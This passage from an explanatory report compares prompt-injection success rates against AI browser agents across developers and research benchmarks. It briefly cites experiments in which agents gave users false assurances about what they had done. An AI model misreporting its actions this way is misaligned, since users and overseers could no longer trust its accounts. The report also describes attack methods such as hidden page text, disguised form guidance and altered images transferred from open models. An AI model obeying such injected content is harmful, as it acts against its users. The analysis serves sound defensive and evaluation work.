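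OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent on the attacks it had found and gave the new version to all users. It published no attack success rates from before or after the change, so outsiders can't judge how much the training helped. The company advises users to stay logged out when a task doesn't require an account, and to give the agent narrow instructions. It thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

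OpenAI does publish a score for connectors, which link its models to other services. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. These scores aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's browser results, because OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic gave red-teamers ten attempts at a browser agent. GPT-5.5's 3.7% shortfall only happens to match Opus 5's rate in Anthropic's test.

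VentureBeat also notes that Google and Meta gave no such figure in their system cards, and that Google listed prompt injection for Gemini 3 under mitigations. A model's card wouldn't necessarily cover Gemini in Chrome, where the browser adds its own protections. Perplexity responded to the problems in Comet with a statement on 22 October 2025, the day after Brave's second post. Its security team called malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry", as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land.

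The closest thing to a shared measure is a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security company Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers. It extends the public competition on indirect prompt injection with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they transferred well between models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

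The gap between developers is large, and the setup doesn't obviously favor Claude, since Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards while the other companies' public services may have included some. But the comparison can't establish which browser is safest, because Anthropic ran and published it, and the scenarios cover coding and tool use as well as computer use.

### One model, three very different rates

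Claude Opus 4.5 appears in two of the research projects from earlier sections as well as in Anthropic's own test:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate measures | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | all attempts by participants, usually requiring the agent to hide the attack | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model only | attempts by an adaptive attacker, counting only attacks the model encountered | 8.0% |
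| RedTeamCUA | injected posts, messages and files during complete tasks | 83% |

The highest of the three rates is more than 160 times the lowest, although the model is the same, so none of them can be taken as the model's overall vulnerability. The competition's rate includes failed drafts, and most of RedTeamCUA's attacks targeted files that a browser agent might not be able to reach.

Comparing Anthropic's results with AdvWeb's 97.5% is even harder because the underlying models also differ. AdvWeb counted an attack as successful if GPT-4V took one wrong action, whereas Anthropic's later test used much newer models and measured whether an injection achieved its aim. The difference between 97.5% and 3.7% probably reflects real progress in the models, but nobody could calculate how much from these two numbers.

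### Attacks the developers don't name

Neither Anthropic's discussion of prompt injection in the Opus 5 card nor OpenAI's post on Atlas mentions AdvWeb, EIA or any of the altered-image attacks. Either company may have tested similar attacks without naming them. Anthropic's browser attacks reach the agent through page text as well as screenshots, so some of them could resemble AdvWeb's hidden text.

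The omission matters most for attacks that contain no obvious instruction. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in the material an agent processes, and its probes look for such instructions. AdvWeb's texts seem to fit the definition, but EIA's guidance could pass for part of an ordinary form. A WebMirage photo contains no instruction, and a classifier wouldn't flag the choice of one guitar over another as dangerous.

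WARD failed against AdaptiveVPI's ordinary notices, which is a reason to take seriously attacks that look like a normal part of the page. Anthropic's safeguards are different and may do better, but the zero in its auto mode results can't show whether they do unless the 129 scenarios include such attacks.

The strongest test of an altered-image attack is to optimize the image directly on the target model. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can do this for Claude and GPT, because they keep the models' weights private. Outside researchers can optimize an image on an open model and try it on Claude or GPT, but if it fails, an image optimized directly on those models might still work.

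### From an injected page to a confirmed theft

Researchers carried out the attacks on Comet, Fellou and Operator as demonstrations and did not target customers. Malicious instructions on a public website would be evidence of an attempted attack. To confirm harm, an investigator would also have to show that an agent read the page and followed the instructions, and that the user lost something as a result.

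Much of that evidence would be in the developer's logs. The user may notice nothing, and the false assurances in the AgentTell experiments suggest that the agent's own account is unreliable.

OpenAI says it watches for attacks across its services and uses the techniques it observes to improve its defences. Its post on Atlas doesn't include a count of those attacks or a case in which a customer lost money or data. The post is evidence that developers expect real attackers, but not of how often they have succeeded.
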